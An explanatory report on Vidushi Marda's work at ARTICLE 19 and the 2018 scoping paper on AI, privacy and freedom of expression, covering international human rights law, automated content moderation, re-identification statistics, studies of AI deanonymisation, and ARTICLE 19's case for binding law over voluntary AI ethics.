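# Vidushi Marda's work on AI, freedom of expression and privacy at ARTICLE 19

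## Who is Vidushi Marda, and what law does her work at ARTICLE 19 rest on?

Vidushi Marda is a lawyer and researcher who studies how machine learning affects human rights. From 2017 until at least March 2021 she worked with ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation with its head office in London, first as a fellow and then on its staff. She was the primary author of *Privacy and Freedom of Expression in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a scoping paper from ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, a London non-profit that investigates surveillance. In it, the two organisations asked governments and companies to hold AI to existing human rights standards. Those standards come mainly from two texts that the United Nations adopted in 1948 and 1966, so much of the argument is about how these older rules apply to AI.

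### Marda's career

Marda earned her law degree at Christ University in India, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Vidushi Marda*. She then worked at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, on access to knowledge, big data, network neutrality (the rule that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), and privacy and free expression in internet governance.

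Marda's connection with ARTICLE 19 began with its Internet of Rights Fellowship. ARTICLE 19 called for applications in February 2017, and the Centre for Internet and Society's *Vidushi Marda selected for Internet of Rights Fellowship* puts her in the 2017–2018 cohort. Her task was to bring human rights into "Ethically Aligned Design", a document then being drafted by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional body behind the Wi-Fi standard. She worked through three IEEE committees: one on general principles, one on law, and a new one on the use of AI in public services.

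By August 2018 Marda had a staff post at ARTICLE 19. Jackson (2018) named her as primary author of the scoping paper in *Vidushi Marda on Civil Society, Artificial Intelligence, and the Future*, an interview for the National Endowment for Democracy in the United States. His introduction to the web version, *Forum Q&A*, gives her title as Digital Programme Officer. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) called her a senior programme officer in January 2021, and the Taipei Times (2021) gave her title as digital program manager at ARTICLE 19 that March.

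It is harder to establish when Marda left ARTICLE 19. Two profiles titled *Vidushi Marda*, one from the Social Science Research Council and one from Data & Society, are undated. The Council's profile calls her an independent lawyer in its heading, but its text says she leads ARTICLE 19's research on machine learning. Data & Society's profile describes her as an independent lawyer and co-executive director of REAL ML (Research, Engagement, Advocacy and Lived Experience in Machine Learning), a network of researchers, journalists and policy specialists who document harms from algorithms. Her involvement in REAL ML does not settle the date either, because she sat on its steering committee while she was still at ARTICLE 19. REAL ML held its first workshop in 2019, and she and Anna Bacciarelli later ran it together as a project of Code for Science and Society, its non-profit fiscal sponsor.

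The dates matter because ARTICLE 19 often publishes in its own name. Its evidence to a House of Lords committee in September 2017 names no author, although Marda was by then one of its fellows. In later years, Anna Oosterlinck delivered the organisation's statement to a UN consultation on AI governance (Oosterlinck, 2026, *Informal Stakeholder Consultation On the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*), and Tech Policy Press' *Dinah van der Geest* credits van der Geest with leading ARTICLE 19's work on data-intensive technologies. Anything ARTICLE 19 submitted after March 2021 is therefore best treated as the organisation's work unless it carries Marda's name. She did not leave the field, however. Data & Society describes her as a regular contributor to UN resolutions on privacy and expression, but does not say for whom.

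### ARTICLE 19 and the AI forums

According to ARTICLE 19's *Defending expression since 1987*, J. Roderick MacArthur, Aryeh Neier and Martin Ennals founded the organisation in 1987, and its first purposes included documenting censorship. It takes its name from the article on free expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In its report on 2022, ARTICLE 19 (2023) listed nine regional hubs and five themes, including media independence, the protection of journalists and human rights in digital spaces.

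ARTICLE 19 came to AI through its work with the engineers who build and maintain the internet. Its *Submission of Evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2017) describes its staff's efforts since 2014 to write human rights into the founding documents of three technical bodies: the IEEE; the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates domain names; and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data. ARTICLE 19 was already working with these bodies when they and their members turned to AI. By April 2018 it had made several submissions to the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems and co-chaired several of the initiative's working groups. It had also given guidance at the IETF on using AI to manage networks.

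ARTICLE 19 had also joined the Partnership on AI, a forum that Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Facebook and IBM had set up to discuss good practice. The Partnership had 26 partners when ARTICLE 19 announced its membership and promised to push for an approach based on human rights. It took part in these forums because, as it and Privacy International observed, companies and technical bodies developed most AI systems, and their policy processes often left out human rights. ARTICLE 19 could argue its case there but could not enforce anything, a weakness that later contributed to its objections to voluntary ethics.

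ARTICLE 19 had still published little on AI at this stage. The introduction to its *Governance with teeth* (2019) lists two publications on AI and free expression: the 2018 scoping paper and a December 2016 policy brief on algorithms and crime prevention.

### Machine learning and profiling

Marda and her colleagues use "AI" mostly to mean machine learning, which Marda described to Jackson as the use of large amounts of data to make statistical inferences. A programmer supplies the data and a definition of success, and an algorithm adjusts itself until its outputs fit that definition, whereas in ordinary software the programmer writes the rules. Most applications in 2018 used supervised learning, in which people first label examples, such as messages marked as spam or not spam, and the system then estimates the labels for new ones. People therefore make choices when they select the data,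 label them and decide what counts as a correct answer.

Profiling is the automated use of data to infer, score or predict things about a person. For example, a lender might use someone's phone records to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. The inference may be wrong, or it may correctly reveal something the person never chose to disclose. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International interpret the European Union's data protection law to mean that such an inference can itself count as personal data.

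### The rights in the Declaration and the Covenant

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Article 12 protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. Article 19 gives everyone freedom of opinion and expression, including the freedom to seek, receive and pass on information through any medium and across borders. The Declaration is a resolution and not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) of 1966 made both guarantees binding on the states that have joined it. Article 17 of the Covenant covers privacy, and Article 19 covers opinion and expression.

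ARTICLE 19's *Privacy and surveillance* calls privacy and freedom of expression two sides of the same coin. People speak more freely when they know their communications are private, so mass surveillance damages expression as well as privacy. But the two rights can also conflict. A newspaper that exposes an affair exercises its freedom of expression by intruding on someone's privacy, and ARTICLE 19 accepts that data protection law can place a disproportionate burden on legitimate speech.

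Article 19 of the ICCPR protects opinion more strongly than expression. Paragraph 1 protects the holding of opinions without exception. Paragraph 2 protects expression, but paragraph 3 lets states restrict it under certain conditions. The grounds for restriction help explain the difference. They include protecting other people's reputations, public order and public health, and a belief that someone keeps to themselves does not threaten any of these.

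The fullest account of how this law applies to AI comes from David Kaye, who in 2018 was the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report on that right. Kaye (2018), in *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression*, wrote that the right to hold an opinion includes the right to form one by reasoning, free of undue coercion. Re-education camps and threats of violence meant to change someone's mind violate it. In a 2003 South Korean case, the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that oversees the ICCPR, found that coercive "inducements of preferential treatment" can also interfere with the right. The line between persuasion and coercion matters because a state cannot justify interfering with opinion by showing that it served a good purpose. Kaye conceded that there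 was little case law on where that line falls and that the way algorithms select what people see raised more questions than answers.

### The three-part test

Expression is open to restriction, but a restriction has to pass three conditions, and failing one is enough to make it unlawful.

1. **Provided by law.** A public law must authorise the restriction, in terms clear and precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and independent courts must be able to interpret it. A minister's private request to a publisher fails here.
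2. **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve an interest on the closed list in Article 19(3): the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Sparing a government embarrassment is not on the list.
3. **Necessary and proportionate.** The restriction must be the least intrusive measure that achieves the aim, and it must leave the essence of the right intact.

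Kaye applies the same conditions to laws against incitement to hatred, even though Article 20 of the ICCPR requires states to have such laws.

The text on privacy is looser. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference but does not list permitted aims. The Human Rights Council and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights nevertheless hold that any interference must meet standards of legality, necessity and proportionality. In support, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International cite *Toonen v. Australia*, a 1994 decision of the Human Rights Committee. Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights campaigner in Tasmania, complained about the state's criminal code, which made sex between consenting men a crime. The ban had a basis in statute, and Tasmania defended it as a way to protect public health against HIV and to protect public morals, both aims that human rights law recognises. The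 Committee rejected this defence. It held that an interference with privacy must be "proportional to the end sought", and that criminal punishment was not a proportionate way to prevent the spread of HIV. On morals, it noted that the authorities were not enforcing the ban, which suggested that they did not regard it as essential.

A government can usually pass a law and name a respectable purpose for it, but that last condition, necessity, is harder to meet. The government must show that nothing milder would have done, which requires evidence about whether the measure works at all. Marda told Jackson that people should ask whether a given AI technique is even effective before they debate its use, and that question is already part of the necessity condition.

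ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International acknowledged that in 2018 no international standard dealt explicitly with AI and freedom of expression. Their case rests on general rules that apply whatever technology is used. A police force that scans faces at a demonstration interferes with privacy and must justify that interference, as Tasmania had to justify its own.

### What states owe and what companies owe

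Human rights lawyers call the person whose right is at stake the rights holder, and whoever must respect that right the duty bearer. Under the ICCPR, the duty bearer is the state, which must not violate the right itself and must protect people against violations by others, including private companies. According to Kaye, states can provide this protection through legislation, conditions on what public bodies buy from AI vendors, and schemes in which companies regulate themselves with or without the state's participation.

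Companies are not parties to the ICCPR, but the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to them. The Principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them as such. They describe themselves as a "global standard of expected conduct" for every business, wherever it operates. Kaye applied them to AI, saying that a company should commit itself publicly to respecting its users' rights, avoid causing or contributing to harm, and look for human rights risks in its systems through due diligence. It should then prevent or reduce the harms it finds, keep the system under review in consultation with the people affected, and offer a remedy to those it has hurt. On this reading, a firm that sells software for scoring job applicants would test it for discrimination before the sale and give rejected applicants a way to complain.

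Kaye wrote that the Principles "require" these steps, but that word is too strong for their legal status. The Principles give companies a *responsibility* and reserve the word *duty* for states. A company's responsibility holds even where the local government neglects its own obligations, but a company that ignores it breaks no treaty. An injured user has to rely on national law, and if that offers nothing, the ICCPR recognises only the state's failure to protect the user. ARTICLE 19's human rights claim against a company is therefore legally weaker than the same claim against a police force, unless a legislature has turned the Principles into statute.

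### How a submission reaches a UN report

A Special Rapporteur is unpaid, serves in a personal capacity and does not speak for the UN. Before writing a thematic report, the rapporteur usually publishes a call for input, and the High Commissioner's office does much the same when the Human Rights Council asks it for a report. Governments, companies, academics and organisations such as ARTICLE 19 reply in writing, but they have no vote on the text and no right to have their points adopted. Other UN bodies seek input in a similar way. ARTICLE 19 (2023) responded to a call for papers by sending the UN's new advisory body on AI a ten-point plan for work on freedom of expression.

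Written submissions are one of several ways to contribute to a report. For his 2018 report, Kaye held an expert consultation in Geneva that June, supported by a European Union grant. He thanked two researchers, Carly Nyst and Amos Toh, for essential research and drafting. A report can also cite published work in its footnotes, as happened with the scoping paper. The Secretary-General then sent the finished report to the General Assembly.

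Such a report is not legally binding, and Kaye himself called his recommendations preliminary. It has influence when others use it, and advocates make sure they do. In September 2019, Germany and Brazil were circulating a draft resolution on digital privacy at the Human Rights Council. At a side event on the draft, ARTICLE 19's Andrew Smith opened by citing the conclusions of Kaye's report, according to Digital Watch's *Privacy in the digital age* (2019). Council resolutions don't bind states either, but they record what governments were willing to endorse, and campaigners can quote them to their national legislatures.

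ARTICLE 19's accounts for 2021 appear to list David Kaye as a trustee, after his term as rapporteur had ended (ARTICLE 19, 2022). This does not show that he favoured the organisation in 2018, but it suggests that he and ARTICLE 19 already saw the law in much the same way. His agreement with its argument is therefore weaker evidence than a sceptic's would be.

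## How does the 2018 report say AI affects privacy and free expression?

The scoping paper that Kaye cited appeared in April 2018, a month before the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International aimed to define the main technical terms, explain how AI affects privacy and free expression, survey existing laws and voluntary schemes, and suggest what campaigners should ask for. They covered only "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning systems that match human abilities in a single domain such as chess, and focused mostly on machine learning.

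The 2018 report covers privacy and free expression together because each depends on the other. Surveillance makes people speak less freely, and people who cannot express themselves have less chance to develop the sense of self that privacy protects. The effect of surveillance matters more to the argument because it means that almost any loss of privacy could also make people speak less freely.

### Ranking, removal and surveillance

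Search engines and social media platforms use machine learning to rank links and posts, and few people read what ranks low. A low ranking can therefore hide a post without anyone banning it, and its author may never learn that it reached no one. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International were particularly worried about news, because readers cannot tell what they are missing if a few companies carry most journalism and keep their ranking criteria secret. Speaking to Jackson about Facebook's newsfeed, Marda asked, "how do I know what I'm not seeing?" Human rights law gives little guidance on ranking, since every feed has to put something first, and the two organisations did not describe what a lawful ranking would look like.

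Platforms also use automated filters to enforce their terms of service. Governments press them to take down illegal or "harmful" material, which gives companies a reason to delete in doubtful cases. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International argued that, as a result, platforms remove speech that a state could not lawfully restrict under the three-part test, and writers start to censor themselves. Filters may also treat a minority group's ordinary speech as abuse if the training data lack that group's slang. In 2018 a user whose post was deleted had little recourse. Complaint procedures were unclear, and a lawsuit would rest on contract law, usually in a California court, where the user would have to show that the platform's terms were unfair.

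Surveillance can suppress speech even if the state never punishes anyone. Marda's example in the interview was sentiment analysis, which governments use to gauge the public mood. The software classifies posts by the attitude they express. Someone has to tell it what to look for, perhaps a name or a religion, and people who know about it write differently. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International considered mass surveillance disproportionate in itself and accepted targeted surveillance only if it passes the three-part test. The chilling effect is plausible, but its size is unknown. The two organisations did not measure how much speech people withhold, and the sources they cited at this point are statements of legal principle, one of them ARTICLE 19's own.

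### Facebook and the word "kalar"

A year later, in *Governance with teeth*, ARTICLE 19 gave an example of automated removal. "Kalar" is a Burmese word for people of Indian origin that nationalists in Myanmar had turned into a slur against Muslims, especially the Rohingya minority. In 2017 Facebook was automatically removing posts that contained it. According to ARTICLE 19, the filter removed posts about the word's history and about efforts to curb hate speech, while people who wanted to use the slur spelled it differently. ARTICLE 19 concluded that Facebook's use of AI had censored legitimate speech and had no demonstrable effect on hate speech.

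Accounts from the time confirm the censorship. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) explains that the Burmese words for chair (*kalar htaing*) and split pea (*kalar pae*) contain the same characters as "kalar", and reproduces deleted posts about both. When the writer Aung Kaung Myat told his friends that Facebook had banned the word, Facebook removed his post and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. Dozens of users reported temporary bans, according to *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, an AFP story in Frontier Myanmar. Facebook's policy chief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa had written that context decides whether a word is hate speech, but *Who Owns a Word?*, by the American digital rights group EFF, reports that posts with "kalar" were often removed whatever the context.

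Other parts of ARTICLE 19's account are less well supported. It gave no source for the change of spelling, which Global Voices had only predicted, based on how Chinese users got around keyword censorship. It is also doubtful whether the filter was AI in the sense of machine learning. A user quoted by Global Voices believed that Facebook was matching a string of characters, and suggested that it also check the neighbouring words. If he was right, a defender of AI could answer that the rule was too crude and that a better system would have allowed references to chairs and split peas.

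### Automated moderation in 2025 and 2026

Later systems only partly support that defence. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested the automated moderation tool of Twitch, a live-streaming site, by sending more than 107,000 comments to channels they had created. On some datasets, up to 94% of hateful messages got through. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, the tool removed every one, because it still relied on particular words.

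Platforms are turning to large language models, which read a written policy and apply it to each post. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared four general-purpose models and four systems built for moderation on posts containing three slurs. Some posts were derogatory, and in others members of the targeted community used the word with pride. No system agreed reliably with the judgement of community members, and all of them did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Giving the models explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. As of November 2026, these systems still could not reliably tell hostile from friendly uses of the same slur.

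Figures from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are better evidence for automation. A Meta spokesperson said its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and find 10% more violations, according to 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a New York Times report. The same article describes Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband to nearly a million followers. Meta marked their accounts for deletion, alleging fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out further review. The spokesperson said Meta's older AI tools had banned all five accounts that the Times raised with the company.

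Even if Meta's figures are right, a lower error rate does not help people who cannot get errors corrected, a problem ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International complained about in 2018. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that appeals against Meta's bans often go to more AI. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, raised due process concerns about account bans in June, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). That autumn, Meta restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time but was still automating more of the work.

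### From collecting data to deciding about people

In the privacy half of the 2018 paper, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International say that many phones, cars and household appliances gather more data than their owners realise, and that their sensors also pick up people nearby who never agreed to it. They call this data exploitation. Companies and governments can then use AI to identify the people the data describe, even after someone has removed the names, and to track them across devices and places.

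Inference is the step that depends most on machine learning. A system can estimate someone's health, sexuality, ethnicity or politics from location data, phone records or social media likes, none of which look sensitive on their own. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that simple classifiers could often predict Reddit users' gender, country or personality type from their comments more accurately than a naive guess, although the results varied with the subject and the attribute. The finding is modest, but Agarwalla and Sayer suggested that larger language models may be able to infer more.

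ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International also wrote that typing patterns can reveal confidence, sadness or tiredness. Marda was more careful when writing with Jackson, saying that new applications "claim" to predict mood from typing, and that the results could be used in an insurance or credit assessment. Her wording is better because the software can cause harm even when it is wrong, since an insurer may raise someone's premium because of a feeling they never had.

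Organisations use such inferences to sort and rank people. In 2016, for instance, IBM promoted software for separating "genuine" refugees from other migrants. Similar scores influence who gets credit, a job, housing or social services. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International pointed out that people often do not know about their score and cannot challenge it. They raised the same concern about "smart" cities and virtual reality, where a system might adjust a person's surroundings based on inferences about them.

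### Checking the 75%, 95% and 69% figures

To show how easily AI can identify people, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International reported that machine learning could re-identify 75% of mobile phone users in a dataset from just two of their apps, and 95% from four. Achara, Acs and Castelluccia published these figures in *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications* (2015), based on data from 54,893 Android users. They were concerned that Twitter had begun collecting lists of the apps on its users' phones. Suppose Twitter removed the names and shared the lists with an advertising company. The company already knows some of the apps on a phone, because its own code runs inside them. If only one list contains all of those apps, the company can tell that the list belongs to that phone's user and see which other apps they have.

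The measure they used, unicity, is a fraction. For combinations of a given size:

unicity = combinations found on exactly one phone ÷ combinations found on at least one phone

Unicity came to 0.75 for two apps and almost 0.95 for four. These are shares of app combinations, but ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International presented them as shares of people. If 97 of 100 phones hold only Facebook and WhatsApp, and the other three each hold a pair of apps that nobody else has, then three of the four different pairs are unique. Unicity is 0.75, but knowing someone's two apps identifies only three people in 100.

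Real phones vary far more than that. The average user in the study had 42 apps, and 98.93% of users had a full list that matched no one else's. But rare combinations raised the headline figure. When Achara and colleagues picked a user at random and then picked apps from that user's phone, which is closer to what the 2018 paper described, uniqueness was up to 50 percentage points lower for small combinations. Uniqueness also fell as they added users, and they warned that their dataset was probably too small to predict the result for all Android phones. They did not use machine learning to identify anyone. App lists also change over time. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) followed 3.5 million people for a year and found that they continually took up new apps and dropped old ones.

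The other figure is that machine learning systems had identified around 69% of protesters who covered their faces with caps and scarves. For this, ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International cited a Guardian story about FindFace, a Russian app that matched photographs of strangers to profiles on the social network VKontakte. Gulf News' reprint of the story, *New app spells the end of anonymity*, gives the app's reliability as 70% and does not mention covered faces. Privacy International's own summary of the story, *Facial recognition app may end public anonymity in Russia*, does not mention them either.

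The 69% almost certainly comes from Singh, Reddy and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Disguised Face Identification (DFI) with Facial KeyPoints using Spatial Fusion Convolutional Network*. They photographed 25 volunteers, none of them described as protesters, in ten disguises. Their software located 14 points on each disguised face, such as the corners of the eyes and lips, and measured the angles between them. It then compared these angles with those of five uncovered faces and chose the closest match. One of the five faces belonged to the same person, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

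| Disguise | Plain background | Complex background |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 90% | 83% |
| Scarf | 77% | 67% |
| Cap and scarf | 69% | 56% |
| Cap, glasses and scarf | 55% | 43% |

The connection to protesters came from press coverage, such as Vice's *AI Will Soon Identify Protesters With Their Faces Partly Concealed*. Police at a demonstration would have to search thousands or millions of faces against a busy background, and a score from a test with only five choices is weak evidence of how well they would do. The FindFace story is better evidence for the general worry, even though it concerns uncovered faces, because the founders said their app searched nearly a billion photographs in less than a second.

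### Language models and anonymity

Research on language models now supports the identification argument better than either of those figures. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts, and had it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues but would have needed hours, and that effort had protected most people who write under a pseudonym.

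Removing names from a text offers limited protection. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people and asked models to identify the interviewees. The best configurations succeeded 47% to 48% of the time. When the researchers masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects models could identify, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Instructing the models to respect privacy cut accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already identified the person.

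Both studies used people who were easier to identify than most. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this about their Hacker News users, and Wen and Li used people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The success rates would probably be lower for people who carefully hide their identities. But a government or employer that wants to frighten its critics does not need to identify all of them, and the low cost lets it try to identify many.

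### Why data protection law falls short

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International viewed the GDPR favourably. It requires a legal basis for using personal data, limits what organisations may use the data for, and restricts fully automated decisions. But they objected that data protection law applies only to data about an identified or identifiable person. A camera system that reads lips in a crowd may intrude on everyone there without linking what they say to their names. Conclusions about a neighbourhood or an ethnic group can also harm its members without involving any individual's data.

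Inference is a separate problem because many laws attach their strongest safeguards to particular kinds of records, although the GDPR can cover an inferred fact once it relates to an identifiable person. Strict rules for medical files do little if a company can estimate someone's health from their browsing history or card payments. An anonymous record can also become identifiable later through a new technique. Language models make this problem worse, since ordinary prose can now be used to identify someone.

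The restriction on automated decisions covers only those that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, so an organisation can argue that it does not apply where an employee takes a real part in the decision. ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International noted that data protection laws often exempt national security, so they do not cover some of the most intrusive government surveillance. Marda doubted that individual choice could make up for these limits. She told Jackson that people would probably be unable to opt out of AI without radical change, because a street camera can identify a passer-by and a computer can then infer sensitive facts from public data.

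### What the authors asked for

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International asked states to review their laws and amend them where AI created threats the laws did not cover. They rejected both the idea that AI was too new for existing law to apply and the idea of regulating the technology without regard to its use. They said states and companies should together treat human rights as the minimum standard for AI, identify which systems are "human rights critical", and let civil society help set technical standards. They also called for strong oversight of any non-binding scheme and asked civil society groups to learn how the technology works, collect case studies from around the world and form coalitions.

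These requests are fairly general for a paper that describes specific harms. The two organisations did not say which systems count as critical or who should decide, and they did not call for a ban on any use. They described the paper as an initial overview. Evidence was also scarce, and Marda told Jackson that this was one of the first problems to come up in meetings with governments, companies or other civil society groups. She said people might worry about AI in Malaysia but could do little without knowing exactly how anyone was using it there.

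Marda's own suggestions in the interview are more practical. She wanted people to ask whether a technique should be used at all, as well as whether it works. A bad system can both violate rights and defeat its developer's purposes, and the "kalar" filter is an example if ARTICLE 19 is right that it did nothing to reduce hate speech. She also wanted organisations to disclose when they apply AI to someone. A person who uses Facebook one day and applies for a loan the next should be able to find out whether the first affected the second. Otherwise, they would not know there was anything to appeal. Such disclosure is a smaller requirement than publishing an algorithm, which Marda thought was not always desirable or possible.

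### The view of general AI

ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International defined artificial general intelligence as a system that shows intelligence across many domains and can learn new skills. They called the runaway technological growth that might follow from it "at the very least, decades away, if not entirely implausible", citing an essay by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They said public discussion of general AI drew attention and money away from existing harms to privacy and expression.

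The leaders of one major laboratory now expect general AI much sooner. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "minimal" version before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both men run a company that is trying to build general AI, and their forecasts don't cover the runaway growth that might follow. Still, the forecasts make it hard to assume "decades away", and even harder to assume "entirely implausible".

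Most of the 2018 report's argument does not depend on when, or whether, general AI arrives. A wrongful account ban or a secret credit score does the same damage either way, and the same legal tests apply. The claim about diverted attention is easier to dispute because it assumes that general AI is remote and that concern about one danger comes at the expense of concern about the other. The two organisations offered no evidence for the second assumption. In an article for Time, volunteers who had helped to write a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI rejected it. They argued that present harms and future risks have common causes, and that setting them against each other makes those causes harder to address.

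Marda's advice to Jackson that civil society should worry less about the development of AI than about harmful applications also depends on the timescale. It makes sense if a system does harm when someone puts it to a particular use, but is less adequate if a general system could be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. The focus on narrow AI has also dated. To unmask people, Lermen and colleagues prompted general-purpose models already on the market rather than training a special system. A regulator that reviews AI one application at a time, as the 2018 paper recommends, now has to deal with products that can each moderate posts, profile applicants and identify anonymous writers.

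## Why govern AI by human rights law rather than voluntary ethics?

In 2018 ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International wanted human rights to be the minimum standard for AI, so that companies and governments could promise more than the law requires but not less. ARTICLE 19's April 2019 paper, *Governance with teeth*, defended that position by comparing human rights law with two alternatives. The first is ethics initiatives, meaning voluntary codes, boards or sets of principles. The second is research on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT), in which computer scientists try to build those properties into AI systems. The paper names no author. One endnote refers to Marda's earlier work on transparency, but that does not establish that she wrote the paper, so the argument is best credited to ARTICLE 19.

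### Ethics without enforcement

Supporters of ethics initiatives think they are useful for going beyond what the law requires. Luciano Floridi and his co-authors, whom ARTICLE 19 quotes, compare obeying the law to following the rules of a game, and acting ethically to playing well enough to win. ARTICLE 19 accepts that such initiatives push people to say what AI ought to do. Its main complaint is that nobody can enforce the resulting principles. When a company breaks its own principles, no independent body investigates, and the people it harmed have no right to a remedy. Often outsiders cannot tell whether the company broke them. Microsoft, for example, said it had cut off some sales on the advice of its internal ethics committee, but did not disclose which sales or why.

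Ethics initiatives also rarely include a rule for resolving conflicts between principles. A code may commit a firm to both safety and privacy but include no guidance for engineers when a safety feature requires more surveillance. Human rights law has the three-part test for such conflicts, and decades of court decisions that may cover a similar one.

ARTICLE 19 also objects that industry controls much of the debate. Companies write most ethics codes themselves, and governments often favour them when appointing advisers. India's AI task force had no members from civil society, and two of the three expert advisers to Britain's AI office came from industry. The experts convened by the European Commission to draft ethics guidelines first called some principles non-negotiable, then dropped them. ARTICLE 19 blames pressure from industry, citing comments by Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the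 group.

The researcher Ben Wagner coined the term "ethics washing" for using ethics initiatives to look responsible while avoiding regulation. Some companies offer ethics in place of law, while others say it is too early to regulate. ARTICLE 19 replies that the delay lets them profit from experiments on the public. Wagner does not reject every ethics code. In remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, he asks for outside participation, external oversight, transparent decisions and a list of standards that is not arbitrary. Much of ARTICLE 19's criticism would not apply to a code that met those conditions, but a person harmed by the company would still have no legal claim under it.

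### Google, Facebook and the ACM code

ARTICLE 19's leading example is Google. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department to improve drone targeting with AI. Google then published AI principles and pledged not to build certain technologies, but ARTICLE 19 could find no demonstrable change in how it made decisions. That August, leaked documents revealed that Google was planning a censored search engine for China. In March 2019 it appointed an ethics board whose members included Kay Coles James, the head of a conservative think tank, whom critics accused of hostility to transgender people. After protests inside and outside the company, Google dissolved the board within days.

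ARTICLE 19 concluded that Google's principles "have no teeth". They did give critics a published standard to hold against the board, and Google gave way quickly, but that kind of pressure works only when the public notices and the company cares. In February 2025 Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. The revised principles still mention human rights. Google needed nobody's permission to delete the specific promises, whereas a state that has joined the ICCPR cannot rewrite Article 17 on its own.

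The Facebook example is good evidence for binding law, but not specifically for international human rights law. Facebook funded an ethics institute in Munich, helped to found the Partnership on AI and backed a resolution on ethical AI in the US Congress. Meanwhile, researchers found that Facebook delivered advertisements unequally by gender and race, and the US housing department accused it of discrimination. ARTICLE 19 saw no sign that the company's ethics work had affected its practices. American civil rights law did put pressure on Facebook. Campaigners used it to sue over discriminatory advertising and obtained a settlement in March 2019.

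ARTICLE 19 also cites an experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and compared their answers with those of a control group. The instruction had no observed effect, which suggests that pointing people to a code does not change their decisions. The participants were responding to hypothetical cases, though ARTICLE 19 describes them as developing new products. The experiment did not test a code backed by penalties, or whether pointing people to human rights law would work better.

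### When face recognition is equally accurate for everyone

ARTICLE 19 is more sympathetic to research on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT), which can change how a system behaves. But it objects that a technical definition of fairness does not establish who owes fairness to whom, or what someone can do after being treated unfairly. New York City's task force on automated decisions included leading AI scientists and had fairness among its principles. A year after the city set it up, according to ARTICLE 19, it still could not do its job because it had no power to investigate the systems the city used.

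Face recognition makes the difference clearer. In 2019 campaigners were pressing IBM, Amazon and others to make their software equally accurate for all racial groups. ARTICLE 19 asked whether a system that achieved this would still threaten privacy and free expression, and whether it would still weigh most heavily on groups that the police had long watched. Suppose a police force wants to use such a system at demonstrations. A code like Google's, a fairness audit and the three-part test would lead to quite different inquiries:

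| Standard | What someone would check | What happens if the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics code | Whether the system is socially beneficial and avoids unfair bias | The company decides |
| Fairness audit | Whether error rates differ between groups | Engineers change the software or its training data |
| Three-part test | Whether a clear law allows the scanning, for a legitimate aim, and nothing less intrusive would do | A court can find the scanning unlawful and award a remedy |

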